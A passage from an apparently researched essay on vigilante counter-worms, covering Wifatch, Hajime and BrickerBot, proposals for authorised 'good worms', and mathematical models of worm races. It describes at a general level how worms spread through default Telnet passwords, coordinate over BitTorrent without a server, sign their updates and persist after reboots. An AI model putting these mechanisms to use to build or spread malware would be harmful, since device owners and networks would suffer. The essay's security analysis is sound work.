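Wifatch protected these back doors against outsiders. Every command had to carry a digital signature, which only someone with the secret key could produce and which each copy of Wifatch could check. A rival who joined the peer-to-peer network therefore could not command the other devices without the key. Symantec accepted that this reduced the risk of a takeover, and Ballano thought the author was probably an expert in cryptography.

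The control channel also let the White Team correct a mistake after release by sending out an update, which Welchia's author could not do. The team did change its copies, for instance by removing a Stallman quotation it found "a bit silly" from the Telnet message and later rewording the message to make its purpose clearer.

A signature shows only that the sender has the White Team's key, and it doesn't limit what the sender can order. Anyone who stole the key could control every copy at once, without having to break into a single device. The White Team and the thief could each try to send an update that replaced the key, and whoever did it first could lock the other out. The police and internet providers would have no central server to switch off. Owners could clear their devices by rebooting, but most didn't know they were infected, and the remaining copies could log back in with the same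 default passwords.

The White Team said much of this itself. It answered the question "Should I trust you?" with "Of course not, you should secure your device." It said owners could trust it not to misuse their devices, "but that is of no help", because somebody could steal the key however well it was protected. It thought a bug that let anybody in was even more likely.

Open code can help outsiders find bugs. Whonix, a project that develops an operating system for anonymous internet use, dismisses written assurances as worthless and bases its own claim to trust on source code that skilled outsiders can audit. Researchers could likewise check Wifatch for hidden attack code and mistakes in the signature check, and Symantec had already studied captured copies before the source code was released. Criminals could also search the code for mistakes, and they had more to gain from finding one and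 no reason to report it.

Wifatch's published code was a weaker basis for trust than Whonix's for three reasons. The release lacked the build scripts and some parts of the code, so a reader could not build the program and check that it matched the copy on a router. The White Team could also change that copy at any time through the peer-to-peer network, so an audit in October might not apply to the code running in November. Finally, people can read Whonix's code, or rely on someone who has, before they install it, while Wifatch installed itself on routers without giving their owners that choice.

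Publishing the code answered some of the questions about what the White Team had written, but readers still could not tell what the team, or anyone who stole its key, would do next, because the code allowed whoever held the key to do nearly anything.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

*The Cavalry Shows Up in the IoT War Zone* (DSHR's Blog, 2015) welcomed Wifatch as the first sign of the good side joining the fight over home routers. *A White Hat Virus for the Internet of Things* (Hackaday, 2015) argued that getting people to change their passwords had proved too difficult, so a virus that closed the open ports might be the better solution, however questionable.

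Ted Harrington, a security consultant quoted by Paganini, compared Wifatch to breaking into someone's home to leave a note about the faulty alarm. The comparison explains why the owner would object but leaves out other people, who also have an interest in the repair because a hacked router can help knock their websites offline. That interest justifies the break-in only if the repair works.

There is little evidence that Wifatch caused harm. Symantec saw no malicious activity in the months it monitored the network, and there seems to be no report of an outage like those Welchia caused. IoTPOT found that Wifatch stopped running services and changed the device's password, which could have inconvenienced an owner who used Telnet. An owner whose router misbehaved would probably have restarted it and erased the evidence, so minor damage could easily have gone unrecorded.

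There is little evidence of lasting benefit either. IoTPOT agrees that Wifatch prevented further infections by closing ports, but it also reports many attacks from devices that carried Wifatch, and concludes that it often failed to remove the malware already there. Some of those attacks may have been Wifatch itself looking for new hosts, since its attempts to guess Telnet passwords would look much like any other attacker's. IoTPOT's short report doesn't explain how it distinguished the two. Measuring how many attacks Wifatch prevented would require comparing similar devices with and without it over time, and nobody appears to have done that.

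Wifatch probably kept criminals off some devices between reboots, which could be months apart on a home router. But it did not remove the underlying weakness. Ten years later, *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a service that checks people's home devices, and its standard warnings still include open Telnet and easily guessed passwords.

Wanner found Wifatch by accident in November 2016 while looking for a device infected with Mirai, a botnet that criminals had built that year from the same kinds of routers and cameras. When he connected to a device over Telnet, he saw the White Team's message. The owner had apparently still not followed its advice.

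## Hajime against Mirai, from 2016

Mirai was a worm that criminals used in 2016 to build a botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders. Like Wifatch, it logged in over Telnet with default passwords, but a central server controlled its copies. For much of 2016 the botnet had a fairly steady 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. One attack sent 623 gigabits a second to Brian Krebs's website. Another, on 21 October, hit Dyn, a company that translates site names into addresses for other firms. Radware's *Hajime* lists Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and CNN among the sites that were unreachable for most of that day. By then Mirai's author, known only as Anna-senpai, had published the source code, so other criminals could build their own versions.

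Hajime was a second worm that infected many of the same devices at the same time. Its author claimed to be protecting them.

### How Rapidity Networks found it

After Mirai's code was released on 30 September, the security firm Rapidity Networks set up honeypots that imitated the devices Mirai infected. On 5 October, one of them recorded an intruder that behaved much like Mirai but proved to be a different and more sophisticated program. In *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis (2016) named the program after the Japanese word for "beginning", because Mirai means "future".

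A configuration file in the worm was dated 26 September, four days before Anna-senpai released Mirai's source code, so Hajime's author had probably not copied Mirai. Most of Hajime's scanning code came from the program behind LizardStresser, the attack service that Wifatch's developers had hoped to deprive of routers. Most of the author's files were timestamped between 15:00 and 23:00 UTC, and none between midnight and 05:00, which would fit someone living in Europe. Nobody seems to have identified the author since.

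Hajime's author evidently read the report. The worm encrypted messages between its copies, but a programming mistake gave every copy the same key. Administrators could therefore recognise Hajime's traffic by a fixed sequence of bytes, which Edwards and Profetis published. By the time Symantec examined the worm in 2017, the author had fixed every bug in the report, and none of the published signatures still worked. The author had also started to sign messages "Hajime Author", using the name the researchers had made up for the worm.

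Symantec thought the report had served as free quality assurance for a malware author, and argued that researchers should rarely publish the mistakes they find in malware. In this case the correction also helped researchers, because each copy now generated its own key, which later let them count the copies accurately.

### A botnet without a server

Hajime began by guessing passwords. Its first list had 12 username and password combinations, and by 2017 the list had all of Mirai's combinations plus two more. Once logged in, Hajime installed a small program that fetched the main program from the attacking device.

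The main program joined the public directory of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users find one another without a central server. Every copy of Hajime computed the same search term from the day's date and used it to find other copies that held the current configuration file. For each type of processor, this file listed the latest versions of the core module, which handled communication, and the attack module, which scanned for new devices. A copy that found a newer version downloaded it from its peers and ran it. The author could therefore replace any part of the worm on every device, and the police had no server to seize.

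In October 2016 each Hajime file had a field that looked like a digital signature, but the worm did not check it. Someone who had worked out the file format might have been able to send their own module to the copies. By 2017 every copy accepted only messages signed with the author's key. This shut out rivals but, as with Wifatch, anyone who stole the key would have controlled the whole network.

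Hajime hid itself more carefully than Wifatch. It deleted its own file after starting and appeared in the list of running programs as an ordinary Telnet service. It then blocked four ports that other malware used to get in. Ports 23 and 5358 carry Telnet, while internet providers use 7547 and sometimes 5555 to manage their customers' routers remotely. Blocking the last two may have kept some providers from reaching the routers they managed.

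About every ten minutes, the worm displayed a message on the device's terminal that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who looks for security flaws to get them fixed. Few owners would have seen this message or Wifatch's, and Hajime's was less informative. It didn't include advice to change the password, and its author's contact line read "CLOSED".

### Changing hands at every reboot

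Hajime did not install patches on the devices it infected, and for its first year and a half, rebooting a device undid its changes, as was also true of Wifatch. Symantec wrote that a device might be infected with Mirai one day, with Hajime after the next reboot, and with some other worm after that.

In a simple model, Hajime holds a share h of the vulnerable devices and Mirai holds the rest, all devices reboot equally often, and all copies probe random addresses at the same speed. The first worm to reach a rebooted device infects it, and Hajime is first with probability h. If every device reboots once, Hajime loses a fraction h(1 − h) of all devices to Mirai and takes (1 − h)h from it. The gain and loss are equal, so on average Hajime's share stays the same, whether it started at 10% or 90%.

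Suppose each copy of Hajime probes k times as fast as a copy of Mirai. Hajime then infects a rebooted device first with probability kh/(kh + 1 − h), and its share, h, grows only if k is greater than 1. A counter-worm that lives in memory therefore has to scan faster than the malware to increase its share, and has to keep scanning for as long as the malware does.

Hajime tried to exploit at least one flaw in home routers far more often than Mirai did. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked both worms' attempts in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, a peer-reviewed study presented in 2019. The exploit hid commands in a setting meant to hold the name of a time server. A router without the flaw treated the commands as a name and tried to look it up. Since no such name existed, the query went to one of the internet's 13 root name servers. The researchers had a 20% sample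 of the queries to one of these servers and counted 125 million attempts between November 2016 and April 2018. Hajime made 96.6% of them and Mirai 3.3%.

Hajime probably won control of many of the routers with that flaw. The sample does not cover guessed Telnet passwords, Mirai's main way in. It does give an idea of how much unwanted traffic a counter-worm can generate, although nobody seems to have reported that Hajime brought down a network, as Welchia had.

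On 26 March 2018 Hajime's author released a core module that restarted after a reboot. It worked on only one type of processor, which was in 74.2% of the devices that Herwig and colleagues measured that spring. Hajime's protection could now last on those devices, but their owners could no longer remove the worm by rebooting, which was the easiest method and the one Wifatch's developers had pointed out to the owners of devices they infected.

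### Counting the infected devices

Estimates of Hajime's size range from about 16,000 to 300,000 devices. *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, gives a figure near each end. Kaspersky's researchers found 15,888 infected devices by searching BitTorrent's directory for devices offering Hajime's configuration file. They found 297,499 by posing as a source of the file and recording which devices requested it. They trusted the larger number more because the directory returns only part of its list of sources. News reports in April 2017, such as Paganini (2017), *The Hajime Botnet continues to grow and implements a new attack technique*, used the larger number.

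| Source | Period | What it is based on | Devices |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Edwards and Profetis | October 2016 | Attacks on honeypots and an assumed scanning speed | 130,000–185,000 |
| Symantec | 2017 | A "modest" estimate of the peer-to-peer network | tens of thousands |
| Securelist | to April 2017 | Hosts that requested the configuration file during the whole research period | 297,499 |
| Herwig and colleagues | January to May 2018 | Copies active within the same 20 minutes | about 40,000, with a peak of 95,746 |

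Edwards and Profetis estimated the botnet's size from the 70 to 100 Hajime attacks that each of their honeypots received per day. The worm scanned about 86% of all internet addresses, which implied a total of 260 to 370 billion attempts a day. They divided this total by 2 million, the most attempts they assumed one device could make in a day. If the typical device made only 1 million, the botnet was twice as large as they calculated.

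Herwig and colleagues wrote a program that computed each day's search term the same way the worm did, then queried BitTorrent's directory every 16 minutes for all the addresses offering the configuration file. Because a single reply could list only some of them, the program repeated the query until the replies contained almost nothing new. The researchers also offered the file themselves and recorded the addresses that requested it. They then contacted each address and started an encrypted exchange, in which a copy of Hajime sends its public key. They counted each distinct key as one copy, so they did not need to assume a scanning speed.

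Keys are better than IP addresses for counting infected devices, because many devices can share one address and a device's address can change several times in a week. During ten quiet days in March 2018, Herwig and colleagues found 20 keys for every address in South Korea, while in Brazil the average copy of Hajime appeared at 1.3 addresses.

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Herwig and colleagues collected 10.5 million keys in 126 days, although only about 40,000 copies were usually active at once. A copy made a new key whenever it restarted or installed a new core module, so an average of 84,000 new keys appeared each day. At that rate, a count of distinct keys would pass 300,000 within four days. Kaspersky's 297,499 is also a running total, so it is compatible with Symantec's estimate of tens of thousands.

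The median copy of Hajime lasted about five hours. Herwig and colleagues could not confirm that reboots, the obvious explanation, were the cause. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a month in developed countries and about once a day in developing ones, so if reboots were the cause, copies in the United States should have lasted longer than those in Brazil or India. Instead, they had shorter lives. Hajime protected a typical device for a few hours at a time, and nobody knows how often criminals took over a device before Hajime returned.

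### New exploits

Hajime at first used passwords to get into devices, but its author kept adding other methods. On 24 March 2018 it gained an attack module containing Chimay-Red, an exploit for MikroTik routers from a leak of CIA hacking tools. Copies of Hajime checked for updates at midnight UTC. Herwig and colleagues counted an average of 42,674 active copies in the last hour of 24 March, 71,026 in the first hour of 25 March, and 93,467 at the start of 26 March. Russia had about 500 infected devices before the update and nearly 6,000 within ten hours of it.

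Hajime's author was quick to use new flaws. On 8 May 2018, Hajime began exploiting two flaws in Dasan's fibre-optic home routers, ten days after a security website published them. The botnet reached its highest recorded size 31 hours later, and most of the newly infected devices were in Mexico.

The new exploits did more to enlarge Hajime's botnet than to secure the routers. Hajime blocked four ports, but these did not include port 80, through which it attacked the Dasan routers, or any of the ten ports on which it looked for MikroTik routers. Unless Hajime's author closed these routes in some way that Herwig and colleagues did not record, other intruders could still use them after Hajime had infected a router. The author had a reason to leave port 80 open, because blocking it might have cut owners off from the router's settings page. A defender of Hajime could say that it reached the routers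 before criminals who were about to use the same flaws, but this would be a good argument only if Hajime had then kept the criminals out.

### Was the author a white hat?

Nobody found a module in Hajime for attacking third parties. Trend Micro's *Uncleanable and Unkillable* contrasts Hajime with Mirai on this point. Herwig and colleagues, who downloaded 47 new modules in the spring of 2018, also report that Hajime had only been used to spread.

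Edwards and Profetis had thought it likely that the author was building the botnet to sell DDoS attacks or to install other criminals' software for a fee. They did not rule out a research project or a hobby. The long period without an attack makes the criminal explanations less likely, because a criminal would probably have tried to make money from the botnet.

The more patient a criminal would be, the weaker the absence of attacks is as evidence that Hajime's author was sincere. If, for illustration, a criminal had a 10% chance of using such a botnet in any given month, the chance of no attack in the 20 months from October 2016 to May 2018 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A sincere white hat would almost certainly launch no attacks, so 20 months without one would multiply the odds that the author was sincere by about eight. But if a criminal was saving the botnet for one special occasion, with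 a 2% chance of arising in any month, the same 20 months would multiply those odds by only about 1.5.

The blocked ports are weaker evidence, since criminal malware also blocked ports to keep rivals out. The white-hat message is weaker still, because its signature proves only that it came from whoever controlled the worm, and a criminal could just as easily have signed the same words. On 2 April 2018 the author replaced the message with Archimedes' boast that he could move the world with a lever and a place to stand. This could be a joke, or a remark about what tens of thousands of routers can do.

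Some of the choices Hajime's author made are hard to explain as protection. The author disguised the program and never offered a way to get in touch, while Wifatch's developers left their code readable and eventually published most of it. The disguise may have been innocent, because breaking into other people's devices is illegal and criminals would have wanted to find and remove the worm. But the author also kept a function that opened a command line on any infected device, which Hajime didn't need in order to block four ports.

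Hajime's author was probably not an ordinary criminal. That would not have reassured network operators much because, as with Wifatch, nobody could tell from the existing code what the next update would do. Defenders would also have had little time to react. Herwig and colleagues found that nearly all copies switched to a new core module soon after midnight. If the author had published an attack program shortly before midnight, most of the botnet could have been running it within the hour.

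Nor could anyone else have switched Hajime off. Herwig and colleagues considered four ways to do it:

- Owners or manufacturers could patch all the devices, but there were too many kinds.
- BitTorrent programs could refuse to look up Hajime's search terms. The author could then adopt the search terms of popular files, and the block would hit ordinary users.
- Researchers could fill the part of the directory around Hajime's search terms with machines of their own, so that copies of the worm no longer found each other.
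- Internet providers could block the addresses of infected devices, along with everyone who shared those addresses.

They concluded that none of these would stop Hajime without harming other users of BitTorrent or the internet.

### What became of Hajime

In September 2017, 360 Netlab's *Is Hajime botnet dead?* noted how little researchers could see of the botnet and announced a public project to track it. Hajime was still active the following spring, with an average of 42,042 copies running at once on 31 May 2018, the last day of the measurements by Herwig and colleagues.

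No later count seems to exist. The most recent evidence is limited to a threat database entry, OffSeq's *Hajime Linux IoT botnet's P2P nodes (activity since Jan 2020)*, which lists machines in Hajime's network. There seems to have been no announcement by the author, no arrest and no attack. The botnet may have shrunk as people replaced old devices, or the author may have lost interest.

Other botnets still exploit the weaknesses Hajime used. A Mirai descendant called Tengu spreads by guessing Telnet passwords, according to SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (2026). IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes another botnet that spreads this way and also breaks into Dasan routers through one of the two flaws Hajime used in May 2018. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet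 Growth* reports that the number of servers controlling botnets rose by 24% in the second half of 2025.

Both of these newer programs survive a reboot. If a counter-worm competing with them does not, a reboot leaves only the counter-worm's devices open to infection by either side, so its share can only fall. A successor to Hajime would have to write itself permanently into other people's devices from the start, or find some other way to keep criminals out.

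### BrickerBot

In 2017 a hacker who called himself Janit0r tried a different approach with BrickerBot, a program that damaged vulnerable devices so badly that no malware could use them. To "brick" a device means to make it unusable.

The security firm Radware discovered BrickerBot when its honeypots recorded 1,895 attacks between 20 and 25 March 2017. According to Radware's *BrickerBot*, the program got in as Mirai did, by guessing Telnet passwords, then overwrote the device's storage and cut its network connection. One of the firm's researchers tested the commands on his own security camera. It went offline, and neither a reboot nor the factory reset button restored it.

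A follow-up, Radware's *BrickerBot* (2017), gives Janit0r's explanation. He had expected Mirai's attacks to force the industry to act. When they didn't, he began "Internet Chemotherapy", his name for a harsh treatment used after milder ones had failed. Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims* adds that, by his account, the program first tried to secure a device without damaging it, and disabled it only as "plan B".

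Janit0r claimed 200,000 disabled devices by January 2017, more than 2 million by late April and more than 10 million by December, when he retired. Nobody has confirmed any of these numbers. Silicon UK reported that the firm investigating the attacks could not verify the first two, and a US government alert, ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), relied on published reports. The claim of 10 million looks high, even though Janit0r also used flaws other than weak passwords and may have counted devices that recovered and that he disabled again. It is about eight times the number of devices that Carna had found with empty or default Telnet logins in 2012, and more than 30 times the number that Mirai usually held in 2016. The network security company F5 noted that even 10 million was tiny beside the 8.4 billion connected devices forecast for 2017 (F5's *BrickerBot*),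 but most of those devices were never open to attack.

There is better evidence that BrickerBot, or something like it, did damage. In the summer of 2017, malware hit modems on the network of BSNL, an Indian internet provider, and left thousands of customers offline for an extended period. Loeb (2017) reports that BSNL blamed default passwords and that BrickerBot's author, Janit0r, e-mailed the news site Bleeping Computer about the incident. According to a local newspaper, the modems remained vulnerable after BSNL reset them, even with new passwords. Janit0r later claimed a part in several other outages, including the failure of Deutsche Telekom's routers in November 2016, which people had blamed on an attempt to spread Mirai.

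BrickerBot was probably not a worm by the definition used for the other programs here. Radware's researchers pointed out that it infected nothing, so its attacks did not multiply as Mirai's did, and a disabled camera cannot attack other devices. The attacks came from a few machines, including outdated wireless access points that Janit0r had presumably broken into. In one wave in April, 15 devices made most or all of 1,118 attacks in 12 hours.

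Janit0r's own statements make the answer less certain. When he retired, he published part of his code, which *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) analyses. This part takes lists of targets from another program, attacks them, and waits for other machines to connect to it over Telnet. Many machines that make unsolicited Telnet connections are already infected with malware, so BrickerBot may have singled out some devices that were attacking others. The published code has no means of copying itself, but it is incomplete and does not run as published. Janit0r said he had held back a tool that was "too dangerous to publish" and could move through a provider's network from a single router. If the tool existed and worked as he described, part of his system spread by itself.

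Mirai could not reinfect a camera that BrickerBot had destroyed, whereas reinfection after a reboot had defeated Wifatch and troubled Hajime. But the owner lost the camera, and the benefit lasted only if the replacement was more secure, which F5's researchers doubted would always be the case. They had noticed a lull in attacks on connected devices in 2017 and thought that BrickerBot or Hajime might have caused it, but they had no data to separate the effects of the two from each other or from the ordinary decline of Mirai. Mirai had already fallen to about 100,000 devices by early 2017, and Janit0r did not claim credit for its weakness in those months, only for the troubles of two smaller botnets.

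He came to suspect that his success had reduced the pressure on manufacturers to improve their products. SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* quotes him as worrying about how the public saw the threat, since researchers kept warning of dangerous new botnets that then seemed to come to nothing within weeks.

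## Proposals for authorised counter-worms and the arguments against them

The people who released Welchia, Wifatch and Hajime were accountable to no one, and the owners of the infected machines could only guess at their motives. Others have proposed that a trusted organisation write a counter-worm, test it and keep control of it.

### The case for a good worm

Rapoza (2003) argued in *Up With Good Worms*, an eWeek column published four months before Welchia appeared, that a trusted body such as CERT could use good worms very effectively. He opposed vigilante worms such as Cheese. Criminals were assembling networks of tens of thousands of compromised machines, mostly through flaws for which patches had been available for months or years, and he wrote that good worms could disable such a network "in a single night".

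Rapoza answered the main objections. To owners who said that nobody may touch their systems, he replied that anyone who leaves a well-known hole open for years has given up responsibility for the machine, which now threatens others. He compared such an owner to someone who deliberately caught SARS, which was spreading in Asia that spring, and then coughed in crowded theatres. That person would expect to be quarantined. Rapoza granted that a worm might break something, but he thought a few more faults on one badly run machine were acceptable if everybody else suffered fewer attacks. He thought worms ran out of control only because nobody had yet designed one properly, with peer review, an expiry date and a limit on bandwidth. It hardly mattered to him if that took a long time, because most worms used old flaws.

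The quarantine comparison is a good one, but it supports public authority more than it supports a worm, because a quarantine officer examines the patient first and has to answer for mistakes. The reader who had compared a vulnerable server to a fire recognised this difficulty in a comment on Schneier's blog post. A government must issue citations and then sue before it can clear old tyres from someone's yard, he wrote, and nobody could do that for every unpatched computer. He concluded that patching without consent struck a reasonable balance.

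The other argument for authorised counter-worms is speed. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, *Vigilante*, 2005). No administrator can respond in that time, and a patch that needs the owner's approval will arrive far too late. Only a defence that spreads like a worm seems fast enough to keep up.

It is hard to test a counter-worm thoroughly and still release it when speed matters. Rapoza can promise a well-tested worm because the flaws are old, but then nobody needs to reach every machine in ten minutes. When the flaw is new, speed matters and there is no time for testing. A trusted body could prepare the spreading code in advance and add the exploit and the patch on the day, but then the code that alters other people's machines would be untested.

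### A controller and a stop order

Henri Isenberg had already worked out many of the controls Rapoza wanted. *Using a benevolent worm to assess and correct computer security vulnerabilities* (Isenberg, 2004), a US patent application filed in December 2002, describes a worm that tries to copy itself to the computers on a network. If it succeeds, the computer is vulnerable. The copy then looks for further weaknesses, for instance by trying to gain administrator privileges, and reports to a central controller program. It can also install a patch, a firewall or antivirus software, and the antivirus software can then delete the worm.

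Isenberg's application includes several ways to restrain the worm:

- The controller can order copies to stop replicating, to delete themselves, or to infect or spare a particular computer.
- An administrator can restrict the worm to certain addresses or operating systems, cap the total number of copies and set how long each copy lives.
- A copy that has not heard from the controller for some time sends it a signal, and deletes itself if no acknowledgement comes back.

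A stop order would have been useful on Welchia's second day. The last control, the limit on lifetime, is better still because it works when the controller has failed. But in Isenberg's example the timer starts when a copy is created, so a copy made in its parent's last minute runs for the full time limit, and the worm as a whole can outlast that limit. To work, the timer would have to count from the first release, and each copy would have to inherit it from its parent.

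Isenberg assumes that the relevant administrator knows about the worm and agrees to it. This removes the main ethical objection, but it also excludes most of Rapoza's targets, which are machines nobody looks after. The worm could still help find vulnerable computers on a large network, which is slow to do by hand.

Even on a company's own network, a friendly worm could reach machines whose owners haven't agreed to it. In Dark Reading's *A (Potentially) Bad Idea Is Resurrected At Microsoft*, George Hulme asks who would be responsible if the worm patched a visitor's laptop and the patch crashed it, destroying data. He thought the method might be safe on parts of a company network where every machine had the same software and somebody had tested the patch on it.

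Hulme was reacting to a New Scientist article of February 2008 about Milan Vojnovic and colleagues at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. According to the article, they wanted software updates to spread between computers like worms, so that no central server would have to handle the load. They had also studied how a worm could waste fewer probes on groups with few uninfected computers. Schneier called the idea stupid, and Microsoft tried to dispel the rumour that it was working on such a thing.

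Several of Schneier's readers told him he had misunderstood the research. One, Kevin Schofield, linked to the paper and said that it measured how efficiently information spreads without a central hierarchy, and mentioned worms only briefly as one application. If he was right, Vojnovic's group had not proposed a counter-worm. An update system can spread patches from computer to computer, as a worm spreads itself, without breaking in. Each computer could pass a signed patch to its neighbours, which would install it only if the signature was valid and their owners had agreed.

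### A race between two worms

The epidemic equation used earlier for one worm can be extended to two. Let M be the number of machines the malicious worm holds, C the number the counter-worm holds, and N the total number of vulnerable machines. Suppose both worms have the same contact rate β, and each can take only machines that neither has reached. Then

dM/dt = βM(N − M − C)/N

dC/dt = βC(N − M − C)/N

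At any moment M and C grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between them never changes.

Suppose again that there are 100,000 vulnerable machines and that each worm doubles every 10 minutes at first. The malicious worm holds 1,000 machines when defenders release the counter-worm on one. Because both spread at the same rate, the ratio stays at 1 to 1,000, and the counter-worm ends with about 100 machines. If the defenders could release it on 1,000 machines at once, it would end with 50,000. They would need to prepare a list of 1,000 vulnerable addresses in advance, and the malicious worm's author could have done the same.

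A counter-worm released late can catch up only if it spreads much faster than the malicious worm. In the example, the malicious worm grows 50-fold, from 1,000 machines to 50,000, while the counter-worm must grow 50,000-fold, from one machine, to reach the same number. Since 50 to the power 2.8 is roughly 50,000, the counter-worm would have to spread about 2.8 times as fast to catch up by then.

Weaver and Ellis reached a similar result by simulation. They modelled 300,000 vulnerable machines and two worms that each sent 200 probes a second from every copy, which implies a doubling time of about 50 seconds. They released the counter-worm as soon as its rival held 0.01% of the machines, or 30. This gave the rival a head start of just under five doublings, or about four minutes. In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the vulnerable machines. The fixed ratio predicts an average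 of 1 in 31, or 3.2%. When they released the counter-worm after its rival had reached 0.1% or more of the machines, it made almost no difference.

Weaver and Ellis add that a counter-worm released at the same moment as its rival would save only half the machines on average. When each worm starts from a single machine, the outcome varies widely by chance, because whichever worm happens to infect its first few machines sooner keeps the lead. In the simplest random version of the model, every final split is equally likely, so the counter-worm has a one in ten chance of saving fewer than 10% of the machines.

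The outcome is different if the counter-worm can also enter infected machines. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) calls such a program a predator. It *vaccinates* a machine when it gets there first, and *terminates* its prey when it arrives second. With both abilities, the counter-worm spreads as if it had no rival:

dC/dt = βC(N − C)/N

Starting from one machine when the malicious worm is already on 1,000, the counter-worm spreads to 99% of the 100,000 machines in under four hours, as in the earlier example with a single worm. But the malicious worm reaches about 99,300 of them first and stays on each for an average of roughly 100 minutes. It peaks at about 94,000 machines, 116 minutes after the counter-worm's release.

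How much those 100 minutes matter depends on the payload. A worm that wipes disks could have erased them before the counter-worm patched the machines. The counter-worm would do more good against a criminal who meant to rent out a botnet for months, because the criminal would have earned almost nothing by then.

A counter-worm does not reduce scanning traffic, even if it displaces the original worm. If neither worm can displace the other, every vulnerable machine ends up scanning for one of them, just as it would have without a counter-worm. If the counter-worm takes over, the traffic continues until its own copies stop scanning, and it can be worse than the original worm's, as Welchia's was compared with Blaster's.

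### Published models

Generating the counter-worm automatically could shorten the malicious worm's head start. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method that turns a captured worm into an anti-worm that removes the original. The anti-worm reuses part of the original's attack, so it targets the same machines. They simulated it against Code Red, Blaster and Slammer with several ways of spreading, and reported that it could be effective, though with important limitations. The method still depends on the malicious worm leaving open the hole it used to get in.

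*Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (Liljenstam and Nicol, 2004) compares counter-worms with filters that block a worm's traffic. Filters that recognised the content of the traffic did better, provided enough networks had them. Where fewer networks had filters, or the filters went only by the sender's address, a counter-worm could do better if defenders released it quickly and aggressively enough. This counts in favour of counter-worms, since filters were far from universal in 2004. But the race against the worm makes quick release a demanding condition, and aggressive scanning is what brings down networks. Liljenstam and Nicol also caution that counter-worms add traffic and increase the risk of failures.

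Nicol and Liljenstam (2005) compared active defences in *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*. They proved that these defences have a fixed order of strength against a worm, and judged them by the number of machines protected, the bandwidth used and the peak rate of scanning. They suggested that active defence might be immediately useful on networks that one company or agency owns, where the legal and ethical questions are less troublesome.

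Patching without a counter-worm is also a race against the malicious worm. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, showed that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the worm's infection rate to the patch rate. If a worm doubles every 10 minutes, each extra 10 minutes in the average time a machine takes to install its patch can double the final number of infections. If 1,000 machines are infected when patching starts, an average delay of 10 minutes allows up to 2,000 infections, and an hour allows up to 64,000. They also found that even "dumb" worms, which probe addresses at random, require very fast patching. They thought automatic patching was feasible, but only if scanning rates were kept within reasonable limits.

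### Weaver and Ellis's dilemma

Weaver and Ellis reject white worms without exception. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A counter-worm often cannot enter a machine that already has malware, because intruders usually close the hole they came through. Slammer did so as a side effect, since the program it attacked never regained control and could not be attacked again.
2. A counter-worm cannot catch a worm with a head start, because the malicious author can copy any trick that makes the counter-worm faster.
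3. To start in time it needs an automatic trigger. The best detectors then available gave a false alarm slightly more than once a day, and each false alarm would release a worm.
4. It can do harm even when it works. If its patch requires a restart, restarting a critical machine may be worse than leaving a stable infection alone.
5. Its author cannot be sure of where it will go.
6. Anyone who releases it without permission commits a crime in most countries. If a government authorises it and it crosses a border, the other country may regard the damage as an act of war.
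7. Anyone who does have permission can use a patch-management system, in which a small program on each machine accepts updates from an administrator. It reaches only the machines that have the program, and it is faster than a worm because it has no need to search for them.

The fifth step is a reply to the security researcher Dave Aitel, who proposed controlled worms he called nematodes. One of his safeguards was a map of the addresses a worm was allowed to travel between. Weaver and Ellis imagine a laptop that catches a nematode in one company and then joins another company's network. Because companies use the same private addresses internally, the map may wrongly indicate that the worm is still in the first company's network. Every copy of a worm carries any wrong entry in its address list, whereas such an error in an ordinary scanner affects only the machines listed.

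The first step is weaker than the others. Weaver and Ellis concede that patch management cannot reliably fix a compromised machine either, since malware often disables it. On home routers, the vulnerability also returned at every reboot, so Wifatch and Hajime had repeated chances to get in that a counter-worm for servers would not have had.

Ryan, one of Schneier's readers, replied to steps 4 and 5 that a counter-worm enters through the same holes as the malicious worm, so it only reaches machines that were going to be infected anyway, and at worst nothing is lost. But some vulnerable machines escape the malicious worm, as the US Navy's computers had escaped Blaster before Welchia infected them. Ryan also overlooks machines with no vulnerability, which lose their connection when the network is full of probes.

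According to steps 6 and 7, patch management does the job better if the owners agree, and the worm is an intrusion if they do not. A defender of counter-worms can question both claims. Against the first, some owners would gladly agree to updates, but their router's manufacturer never built an update system. That is true, but the same manufacturer has probably produced no patch for the worm to deliver, which was the problem with Wifatch.

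The second half is more open to dispute. Intrusion is illegal under most countries' criminal law, but a legislature can change the law and a judge can issue a warrant. Even then, lawful authority to enter a machine is not a reason to use a worm. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Rob Lemos (2005), an editor at SecurityFocus, suggested an alternative for a company's own network. A central system would try exploits on each machine and update the ones it could enter. If something went wrong, only that system would have to be shut down.

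Such a system would also be fast enough for Rapoza's purposes. At 200 probes a second each, 1,000 central machines would cover all 4.3 billion internet addresses in about six hours. A worm would have an advantage only with machines the centre cannot reach, such as those behind a company's firewall, and most of those have an administrator who can be asked. Mike Hoye, answering the same question on the list, thought any administrator who knew of a hole should fix it instead of relying on it to deliver updates.

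Another of Schneier's readers suggested a "caged tiger", a program that does nothing until an infected machine attacks it, and then enters the attacker and kills the worm. It does no scanning and leaves uninfected machines alone. It could work well against a worm that probes at random. If tigers guard more addresses than there are vulnerable machines, an infected machine is more likely to hit a tiger than a victim, and the outbreak shrinks. In Weaver and Ellis's simulation, that would take just over 300,000 addresses, or one in 14,000. But the tiger still has to break in, and it fails against any worm that closes the security hole it used to enter.

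### Bontchev's objections and Schneier's

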